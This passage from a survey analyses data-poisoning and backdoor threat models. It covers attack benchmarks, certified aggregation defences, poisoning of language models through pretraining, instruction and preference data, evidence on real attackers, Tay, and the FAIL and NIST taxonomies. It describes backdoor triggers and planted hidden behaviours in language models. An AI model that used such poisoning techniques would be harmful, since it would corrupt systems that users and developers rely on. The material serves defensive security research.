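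Changing a single condition could sharply lower an attack's success rate. When the victim used a more common training method and randomly flipped and cropped its images, feature collision fell to 51% and convex polytope to 19%. One backdoor attack fell from 69% to 18% against a more widely used network. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time if the target photograph was mirrored, so the attacker needs to know the test input almost exactly. When the attacker did not know the victim's network, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

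Several of these changes affect the victim but not the attacker's goal, knowledge or capability. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that this is true of most of the differences between the original experiments. A fair comparison therefore requires matching the training data, the network and the training procedure as well as the four parts.

Attacks tested at the same poisoning percentage may still not be comparable if the datasets differ in size. With 1% of the data poisoned in every case, success rates varied with dataset size but followed no consistent trend, and whether feature collision or convex polytope succeeded more often depended on the size. Earlier papers had also run few trials, in one case only ten. If the true success rate is 50%, ten trials give a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for the 100 trials that Schwarzschild and colleagues ran.

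They proposed a benchmark with randomly chosen targets, a fixed number of poisoned images and a limit of 8 on the change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the transfer tests, the victim trains only a classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network. The results include two newer attacks, *Witches' Brew* and bullseye polytope, a later version of convex polytope. All figures are success rates in per cent:

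| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, known network | TinyImageNet, transfer, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
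| *Witches' Brew* | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |

On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the bullseye polytope attack rises from 8.5% to 85% if the attacker knows the network and nothing else changes. When the network is unknown and 1% of the data is poisoned, the convex polytope attack succeeds 7% of the time in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, compared with the 50% that Zhao and colleagues report in their survey. However, the two figures come from different conditions, because the benchmark gives the attacker one surrogate network instead of several, and the original paper allowed changes to pixels about three times as large.

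Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the attacks are not easily ranked. Some of the reversals in ranking may be due to chance. *Witches' Brew* beats bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10 when the network is trained from scratch and loses on TinyImageNet, but only by 8 successes to 11, with 25 trials per attack. Feature collision's lead over convex polytope on TinyImageNet with a known network, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

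### Certified defences

Low success rates in a benchmark do not make a system safe. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) responds to Schwarzschild and colleagues by arguing that current attacks still succeed in many settings and that stronger ones may follow. Testing a defence only against known attacks is similarly inconclusive. In *De-Pois*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that most existing defences were designed for one type of attack and could fail against others. They tested their own, more general defence on four types, but those tests do not show whether it works against other types.

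A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated capability can change a particular prediction. The threshold filter has such a guarantee. If the attacker can add at most 33 points, with scores of up to 10, the threshold stays below 6 and the filter rejects the item that scores 6. This holds whatever the attacker knows and however they choose the points. The guarantee covers every goal that requires changing that prediction, but not goals such as slowing the system down or exposing its training data.

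Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain such guarantees for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method splits the training set into k parts and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed rule, such as one based on the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each example to a part. The classifiers then vote on every new input. Adding or removing a training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

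Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 34 votes for "ship", 15 for "plane" and 1 for "truck". Each changed vote can take one from "ship" and give it to "plane", which reduces the lead by two. After 9 changes "ship" still wins by 25 to 24, and a tenth could make it lose. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe against

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

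insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The rule for breaking ties can reduce this by one. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so ρ = 9 protects against 4 altered examples. The attacker may know the data, the splitting rule and even the random seeds used in training, so the defence satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

Levine and Feizi report the attack size at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified:

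| Data and capability | Classifiers | Accuracy without attack | Certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

A guarantee against 9 insertions or deletions is small for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The from-scratch attackers in the benchmark altered 500 images. The guarantee also lowers accuracy, since undefended networks reach about 95% on this dataset. With more classifiers, an attacker has to change more votes, but each classifier learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes.

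The guarantee rises from 9 to 392 if the attacker can only change labels. Because the images are trustworthy in that case, the classifiers can share general visual features learned from all of them, and each needs only the labels from its own part. The increase therefore comes from a different learning method as well as a weaker attacker.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that certificates of this kind also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool a model trained without poisoned data.

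Certified accuracy can be plotted against attack size. For the same victim, goal and capability, the worst-case curve lies on or between the certified curve and the curve measured under an actual attack. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the whole budget again for each test image. An attacker who has to harm many images with one poisoned dataset may do less damage than their curve allows.

### Recent certificates

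Research since late 2025 has tried to narrow the gap between certificates and attacks. Levine and Feizi's method assumes that a single poisoned example can always change a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips it takes to change each vote. If changing each classifier's vote in the ship example takes at least 3 flips, the attacker needs at least 30, and the certificate rises from 9 to 29. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 classifiers certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the older method with 1,000 classifiers. The calculation treats the classifiers as infinitely wide networks, so the result does not carry over exactly to ordinary ones.

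*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) models the attacker's capability as four separate limits, on the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The defence trains thousands of models on random samples of the data with random noise added, and combines their predictions. Its guarantee is statistical and assumes that the attacker cannot see the random choices before preparing the poison.

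The certification method was tested on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, against a backdoor attacker who can make only small changes to the images. With 2% of the training data poisoned, certified accuracy was over 45%, whereas an earlier method offered no useful guarantee once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. This is a clear advance, but the certified accuracy is still low. A classifier that answers "1" to every image cannot be poisoned and would have a certified accuracy of about 50% on this task.

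Rose and Oprea also found that their limits interact. On the full set of ten digits, the certificate tolerated considerably more poisoned examples when each could change by a distance of at most 1 than when changes were unlimited. At a distance of 2, the certificate was nearly the same as with unlimited changes. A defender who can enforce only a loose limit on changes may therefore gain almost nothing from it.

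Mohgaonkar and colleagues can calculate exact answers for infinitely wide networks, but this can be very hard for other models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the exact number of label changes a prediction can withstand is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so they calculate lower and upper bounds. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives guarantees for a broader range of models by bounding the effect of poisoning on training, but the bounds can greatly overestimate that effect.

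*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacker's objective, the permitted changes, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. As in Costa and colleagues' work, the best attack found gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and the solver proves an upper bound, which here serves as the certificate. On a classification task with 100 training points, the two bounds matched within the one-hour time limit for up to 5 label flips. With 6 or more, the solver still produced a valid certificate but could not prove that it had found the worst attack.

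## How well the model fits language models and real attackers

Biggio and colleagues designed the four-part model for classifiers and assumed a rational attacker who picks the best manipulation available. Both assumptions are now in doubt, because language models write text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and many real attackers seem to rely on guesswork and simple tricks.

### Why the vocabulary of classification falls short

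Researchers who poison language models took most of their terms from work on image classifiers. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that these terms are no longer enough. They reviewed 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each.

One problem is that error specificity, the distinction between wanting one particular wrong label and accepting any wrong label, is hard to apply to language models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article about a politician. Many summaries would be acceptable, and there is no list of wrong ones. A summary that leaves out everything favourable can serve the attacker even if every sentence is true.

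Fendley and colleagues therefore distinguish the attacker's "concrete" choices from "meta" choices. A concrete choice is exact text, such as the trigger "cf" or a word that should appear in the output, while a meta choice is a property, such as an insulting tone. For a meta choice, a function φ scores how strongly a text has the property, from 0 to 1, and the attack success rate is the average score of the outputs the attacker wants to affect.

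This average can hide differences that matter to the attacker. If half the outputs are openly insulting and score 1, and the rest are neutral and score 0, the success rate is 50%. It is also 50% if every output is faintly unfriendly and scores 0.5. A propagandist who has to avoid notice would prefer the faint unfriendliness, while someone who wants a scandal would prefer the open insults. The four-part model can still express either goal, but the analyst has to write a suitable scoring function.

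Limiting the size of a change also works badly for text, because adding the single word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Such a limit works for the feasible set Φ of an image attack, where researchers usually assume that a label is still correct if the attacker has changed the pixels only slightly. Attackers who need to preserve the meaning of a text substitute synonyms or rewrite whole sentences.

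Other terms have several meanings. Some authors call an attack stealthy if the poisoned text is hard to detect, while others use the word for attacks that need little poisoned data. "Poisoning" can mean only changes to data, or it can include changes to the training procedure.

### Four specifications and six metrics

Fendley and colleagues replace the earlier terms with four specifications, which are choices the attacker makes, and six metrics for judging the result. Most of these specifications and metrics correspond to something in the four-part model.

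| Item | Meaning | Place in the four-part model |
|---|---|---|
| **Specifications** | | |
| Poison set | The examples the attacker selects, in training and at test time | Strategy for training examples, goal for test inputs |
| Trigger function | How the attacker modifies those examples and their labels | Strategy |
| Poison behaviour | The change in output the attacker wants | Goal |
| Deployment | Whether the attacker also controls the training procedure, and whether test inputs need a trigger | Capability |
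| **Metrics** | | |
| Attack success rate | How often, or how strongly, the behaviour appears | Goal |
| Clean performance | How well the model works on other inputs | Goal |
| Efficiency | How success and clean performance vary with the poisoned share of the data | A security evaluation curve |
| Clean label | Whether a person would give the poisoned examples the same labels | Capability |
| Persistence | Success after further training, a defence or a change of task | None |
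| Stealthiness | How well the poisoned data or the poisoned model avoid detection | None |

Persistence has no place because the formula for the strategy measures the damage as soon as training ends. Fendley and colleagues write δ for whatever the victim does to the poisoned model M_p afterwards, and define

$$\mathcal{P}_{\delta} = \text{ASR}(\delta(M_p)).$$

An analyst could calculate the attacker's objective A after δ in the same way. But the attacker would then have to predict δ, and θ has no entry for δ.

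Stealthiness is missing from the attacker model because it depends on the defender as well as the attacker. Analysts usually approximate it by allowing only small changes to the data or by rewarding good performance on clean inputs. Neither shows whether a particular filter or reviewer would notice the attack.

None of the ten items in the review's scheme describes the attacker's knowledge, though Fendley and colleagues discuss it elsewhere. They note that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, and they distinguish "task-aware" attackers, who know what the victim will use the model for, from "task-blind" ones, who don't. Some papers leave readers to work out from the experiments what they assume the attacker knows, an omission that a four-part description prevents.

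### Pretraining, instructions and preferences

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and the attacker's position differs in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text. Instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests, and preference training teaches it which of several possible answers people prefer.

| | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Preference training |
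|---|---|---|---|
| One example | A document | A request and a response | A request, two responses and a choice between them |
| What serves as the label | The text itself | The response | The choice |
| A typical outside attacker | Someone who publishes text | Someone who contributes request-and-response pairs | Someone paid to compare responses |
| What the attacker has to predict | All later training | Behaviour on other tasks, and any preference training | How the choices will change the model's answers |

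A language model learns to predict the words in its pretraining documents, so an attacker who writes one of those documents controls the labels as well as the text. The attack may need only a few hundred documents. The attacker's main difficulty is limited knowledge, because the developer may not yet have decided how to train the model further. Results in the reviewed papers differ on how well poison survives such training. Further training on clean examples completely removed a backdoor triggered by headlines about future events, but did not remove several others, including one that affected the code a model wrote.

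Poisoning instruction data lets an attacker act later in training and makes a wider range of goals practical. In one study in the review, 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to bias a model, and the bias spread beyond the topics they covered. In another, a model learned to behave, in certain situations, as if its instructions included a hidden sentence such as "describe Joe Biden negatively". A third study poisoned only the instructions, so the analyst has to state which half of each instruction-response pair the attacker controls. One study found larger models easier to poison through instruction data, while two others found that models of different sizes could be equally vulnerable.

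Training on preference data adds a third level to the attacker's bilevel problem, because the poison changes the language model only through a reward model. In the standard method, the developer uses people's choices to train the reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Suppose a dishonest annotator prefers the harmful answer whenever a request contains a certain word. The reward model may learn this rule, but the language model is unlikely to learn it unless that word also appears in the requests used to train it. The attacker therefore needs the capability to influence those requests as well as the choices.

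Fendley and colleagues also report that preference training greatly reduced the effect of poisoned instructions in one study, and they suggest more research on it as a defence. The defence depends on honest annotators, because preference training can expose a model to attack if an attacker supplies the choices.

Models that process images as well as text need a still longer description. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that an attacker may need access to only part of such a system. For example, poisoning the component that converts images into internal representations can change what the whole model writes. A signal in the image and another in the text can also trigger harmful behaviour together, even if each looks harmless alone. An analyst who specifies capability only for the training data as a whole can easily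 miss these possibilities.

### What real attackers seem to do

The best-known challenge to the assumption that attackers are rational optimisers is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by researchers from universities, Meta and security companies. The paper argues that real attackers use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated ones.

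The paper's main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the paper's authors looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have altered to evade detection. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping the image (20). These methods don't require computing gradients, and phishers have used them for decades.

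Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain how an attacker produced a given page. In the slides for a 2023 talk, they rephrase their title as a question and answer that they cannot prove it yet. NIST (2025) omits this caveat when it describes the study in its taxonomy of attacks. The sample is also biased because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. The analysts would never have seen an optimised page that the detector confidently accepted.

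All the case studies in the paper concern evasion. The best comparable evidence for poisoning comes from campaigns in which spammers flagged their own mail as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Like the attacks in the case studies, these campaigns required no calculation, and the spammers needed only many accounts.

Later work has mostly repeated the claim without retesting it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that intruders use gradients. It adds that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a deployed intrusion detector and usually cannot query the detector.

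### Simple attacks can be rational

An attacker can optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as trying random changes to a file and keeping the best one. Spammers who send many variants of an email and reuse those that get through do much the same.

A cheap attack can also be the most profitable one. Suppose a fraudster would gain $10,000 from a successful attack. A crude method costs $100 and works 60% of the time, so its expected profit is $5,900. An optimised method costs $5,000 and works 90% of the time, so its expected profit is $4,000. The crude method is the better choice unless the gain from success exceeds about $16,300. An observer who sees only crude attacks therefore can't conclude that the attackers are irrational, or that they would keep using crude methods if the gain grew.

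A contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed shows skilled people choosing an attack method according to the resources it needs. The contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, and among those who succeeded fully, the team with the fewest queries won. The winners had planned a method that needs many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leaders were using. They finished with 320 queries after 42 days. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished in 12 days. The winners' attack therefore used fewer queries but probably took more labour, although the 42 days include time spent waiting to see how others did.

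Research papers rarely count such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% did not mention costs. According to the slides, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of people's time.

### What access attackers have

An attacker also needs access to the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, 201 of whom answered every question. Of the 271, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. A typical backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, and only 4.7% reported that outsiders had both.

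Data from public sources offer an indirect route. Grosse and colleagues compared the share of such data in companies' training sets with the share that attackers poison in research papers:

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Respondents with this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |
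| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

Another 20.7% of respondents did not answer. The figures marked "under" are estimates because the answer options did not match these ranges. Grosse and colleagues conclude that many papers study a situation that is rare in practice. The mismatch is probably larger than it looks from the table, because even if a company takes 20% of its data from the web, no single attacker controls all of that data.

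The survey is weaker evidence about large language models. It excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and many respondents used smaller datasets than those used for pretraining. An attacker who needs a fixed number of documents may also succeed by poisoning a tiny share of the data. 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, so someone could attack their systems by poisoning a model before they downloaded it.

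### The worst case and the typical attacker

These findings are compatible with worst-case analysis, because a defence that withstands the most damaging dataset in Φ also withstands one that the attacker chose by habit or at random. An analyst can therefore limit the damage without assuming that the attacker is rational, although predicting the attacker's behaviour does require that assumption. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves consider it appropriate to study attackers with perfect knowledge.

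One objection to worst-case analysis is that a company also has to decide which threats to deal with first. Suppose one attack would cost a company $10 million but has a 0.1% chance of happening this year, while another would cost $200,000 and has a 50% chance. The expected losses are $10,000 and $100,000. A worst-case analysis ranks the $10 million attack first, although the $200,000 attack deserves more of the budget unless the company could not survive the larger loss.

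The worst case also covers only attacks within Φ. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a model is one component of a larger system. Facebook's defence against spam, for example, checks for automated behaviour, illegitimate access and unusual activity before it classifies any content. Such layers can stop an attack that works on the model alone. But a larger system also gives attackers more targets. In one study they cite, researchers poisoned a model by changing its training code, without touching the data. A guarantee against every permitted change to the training data would not cover that attack.

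### Was Tay a poisoning attack?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not publicly explain what it was. The case often appears in lists of poisoning attacks.

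The four parts describe the attackers fairly well:

- **Goal:** The users wanted Tay to write offensive messages, and any offensive message would do. Their success also ended the service, but it is unclear how many of them wanted that.
- **Knowledge:** They knew little about the algorithm or its data, but they could see Tay's replies immediately.
- **Capability:** They could send messages. Whether those messages changed what Tay had learned is the crucial question.
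- **Strategy:** They tried things, shared what worked and repeated it.

Some of the offensive posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from users who told it to repeat their words. That was not data poisoning, since a program can repeat a sentence without learning anything. If Tay later used such sentences with people who had not asked for them, the earlier messages had changed its behaviour, but it might have stored the sentences and retrieved them without changing its parameters. It was data poisoning in the strict sense only if Microsoft trained Tay on the messages. The public record does not show whether it did, so it is safer to call Tay a case of malicious user input that may have included poisoning.

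The idea of a single attacker who maximises a single function also fits Tay poorly. The users had different motives, and many were probably just amusing themselves. An analyst can treat the crowd as one attacker who controls all their messages, which gives a worst case for what they could have achieved together. But the analyst learns little from this about how such a crowd forms or when it loses interest.

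### FAIL and the NIST taxonomy

Other schemes divide up the same facts differently. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features** are the features that the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm** is the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's.
- **Instances** are the labelled training examples available to the attacker.
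- **Leverage** is the set of features that the attacker can change.

Take a malware detector with a publicly known algorithm and private training data. It uses some known features, such as the system calls a program makes, and some secret ones, such as the program's reputation score. A software company wants the detector to block a competitor's harmless app. It can submit programs for training, but an antivirus service decides their labels. The three schemes record this attack as follows:

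| | Four-part model | FAIL | NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one harmless app | Goal | A "success constraint", outside the four dimensions | Integrity violation by targeted poisoning |
| Some features are secret | X̂ | Features | Gray-box knowledge |
| The algorithm is known | M | Algorithm | Gray-box knowledge |
| The training data are private | D̂ | Instances | Gray-box knowledge |
| Only some features can be changed | Φ | Leverage | No separate entry |
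| Someone else assigns the labels | Φ | An assumption, outside the four dimensions | "Label limit" |
| The number of programs is limited | Φ | A "budget constraint", outside the four dimensions | No separate entry |

FAIL gives the most detail about features, because it lists those the attacker can read separately from those the attacker can change. For example, the company might raise a program's reputation score without seeing it, by getting many people to install the program. FAIL is not a complete attacker model by itself, since it includes the goal and the budget only as additional constraints.

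The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, published by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025, classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no separate dimension for strategy and places methods such as feature collision under the classes of attack. It lists six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, the ability to query the model, and the "label limit", which is a restriction rather than a capability. This list covers attacks through source code, which are left out when capability is modelled as a feasible set of training data.

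Its treatment of knowledge is much coarser. NIST describes the dictionary attack on SpamBayes as white-box, meaning the attacker knows the algorithm, features, training data and model. This label makes the attack look harder to carry out than it is, because someone who pastes a dictionary into an email doesn't need to know anything about the stored mail or the current word scores.

For generative models, the taxonomy goes beyond the traditional triad of security violations and also covers misuse and attacks on AI agents, as the OECD notes in its summary. The misuse category is useful for describing poisoning. If a backdoor makes a model answer dangerous requests, the person who knows the trigger gets the answer they wanted, and the harm falls on other people. An analyst could call this an integrity violation, but that would explain little about what went wrong.

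### Cost, detection and time

Grosse and colleagues want cost to be an additional dimension of threat models, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that threat models must include it for both attacker and defender. The model can represent cost mathematically without a new part. The analyst can subtract the cost of each poisoned dataset from A, or remove from Φ every dataset whose cost exceeds the attacker's budget. But it helps to report the cost separately, because a low value of A could otherwise mean either that the attack does little damage or that it does great damage at great expense.

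The attacker's objective can also include the risk of detection, which can change the best strategy. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 1% chance of spotting each poisoned example, and spotting one stops the attack.

| Poisoned examples | Success if undetected | Chance of staying undetected | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 61% | 24% |
| 100 | 60% | 37% | 22% |
| 300 | 90% | 5% | 4% |

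An attacker who ignored detection would use 300 examples, but the best choice here is 50. Calculating this requires knowing how the defender inspects the data, which the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy don't specify. Suciu and colleagues use a simpler measure, the ratio of the model's performance after the attack to its performance before. This is only a rough guide to how suspicious the attack looks. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% and one from 80% to 79.2% both give a ratio of about 0.99, but the number of errors doubles in the first case and rises by only 4% in the second.

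The order of events is harder to fit into the model than the attacker's working hours and computing time, which can be treated like any other limited resource. In the standard formula, the attacker chooses the data once, the victim trains once, and the analyst measures the damage once. But a spam filter may retrain every week, and a language model goes through several kinds of training before anyone uses it. A poisoned document may have no effect if it arrives after the developer has collected the data, or if later training removes what the model learned from it. Adding a fifth part to the description of the attacker would not capture this, because the victim sets the schedule. The analyst has to describe the schedule separately, listing when the victim collects data, which stages of training follow, who inspects the model and when the victim trains it again.
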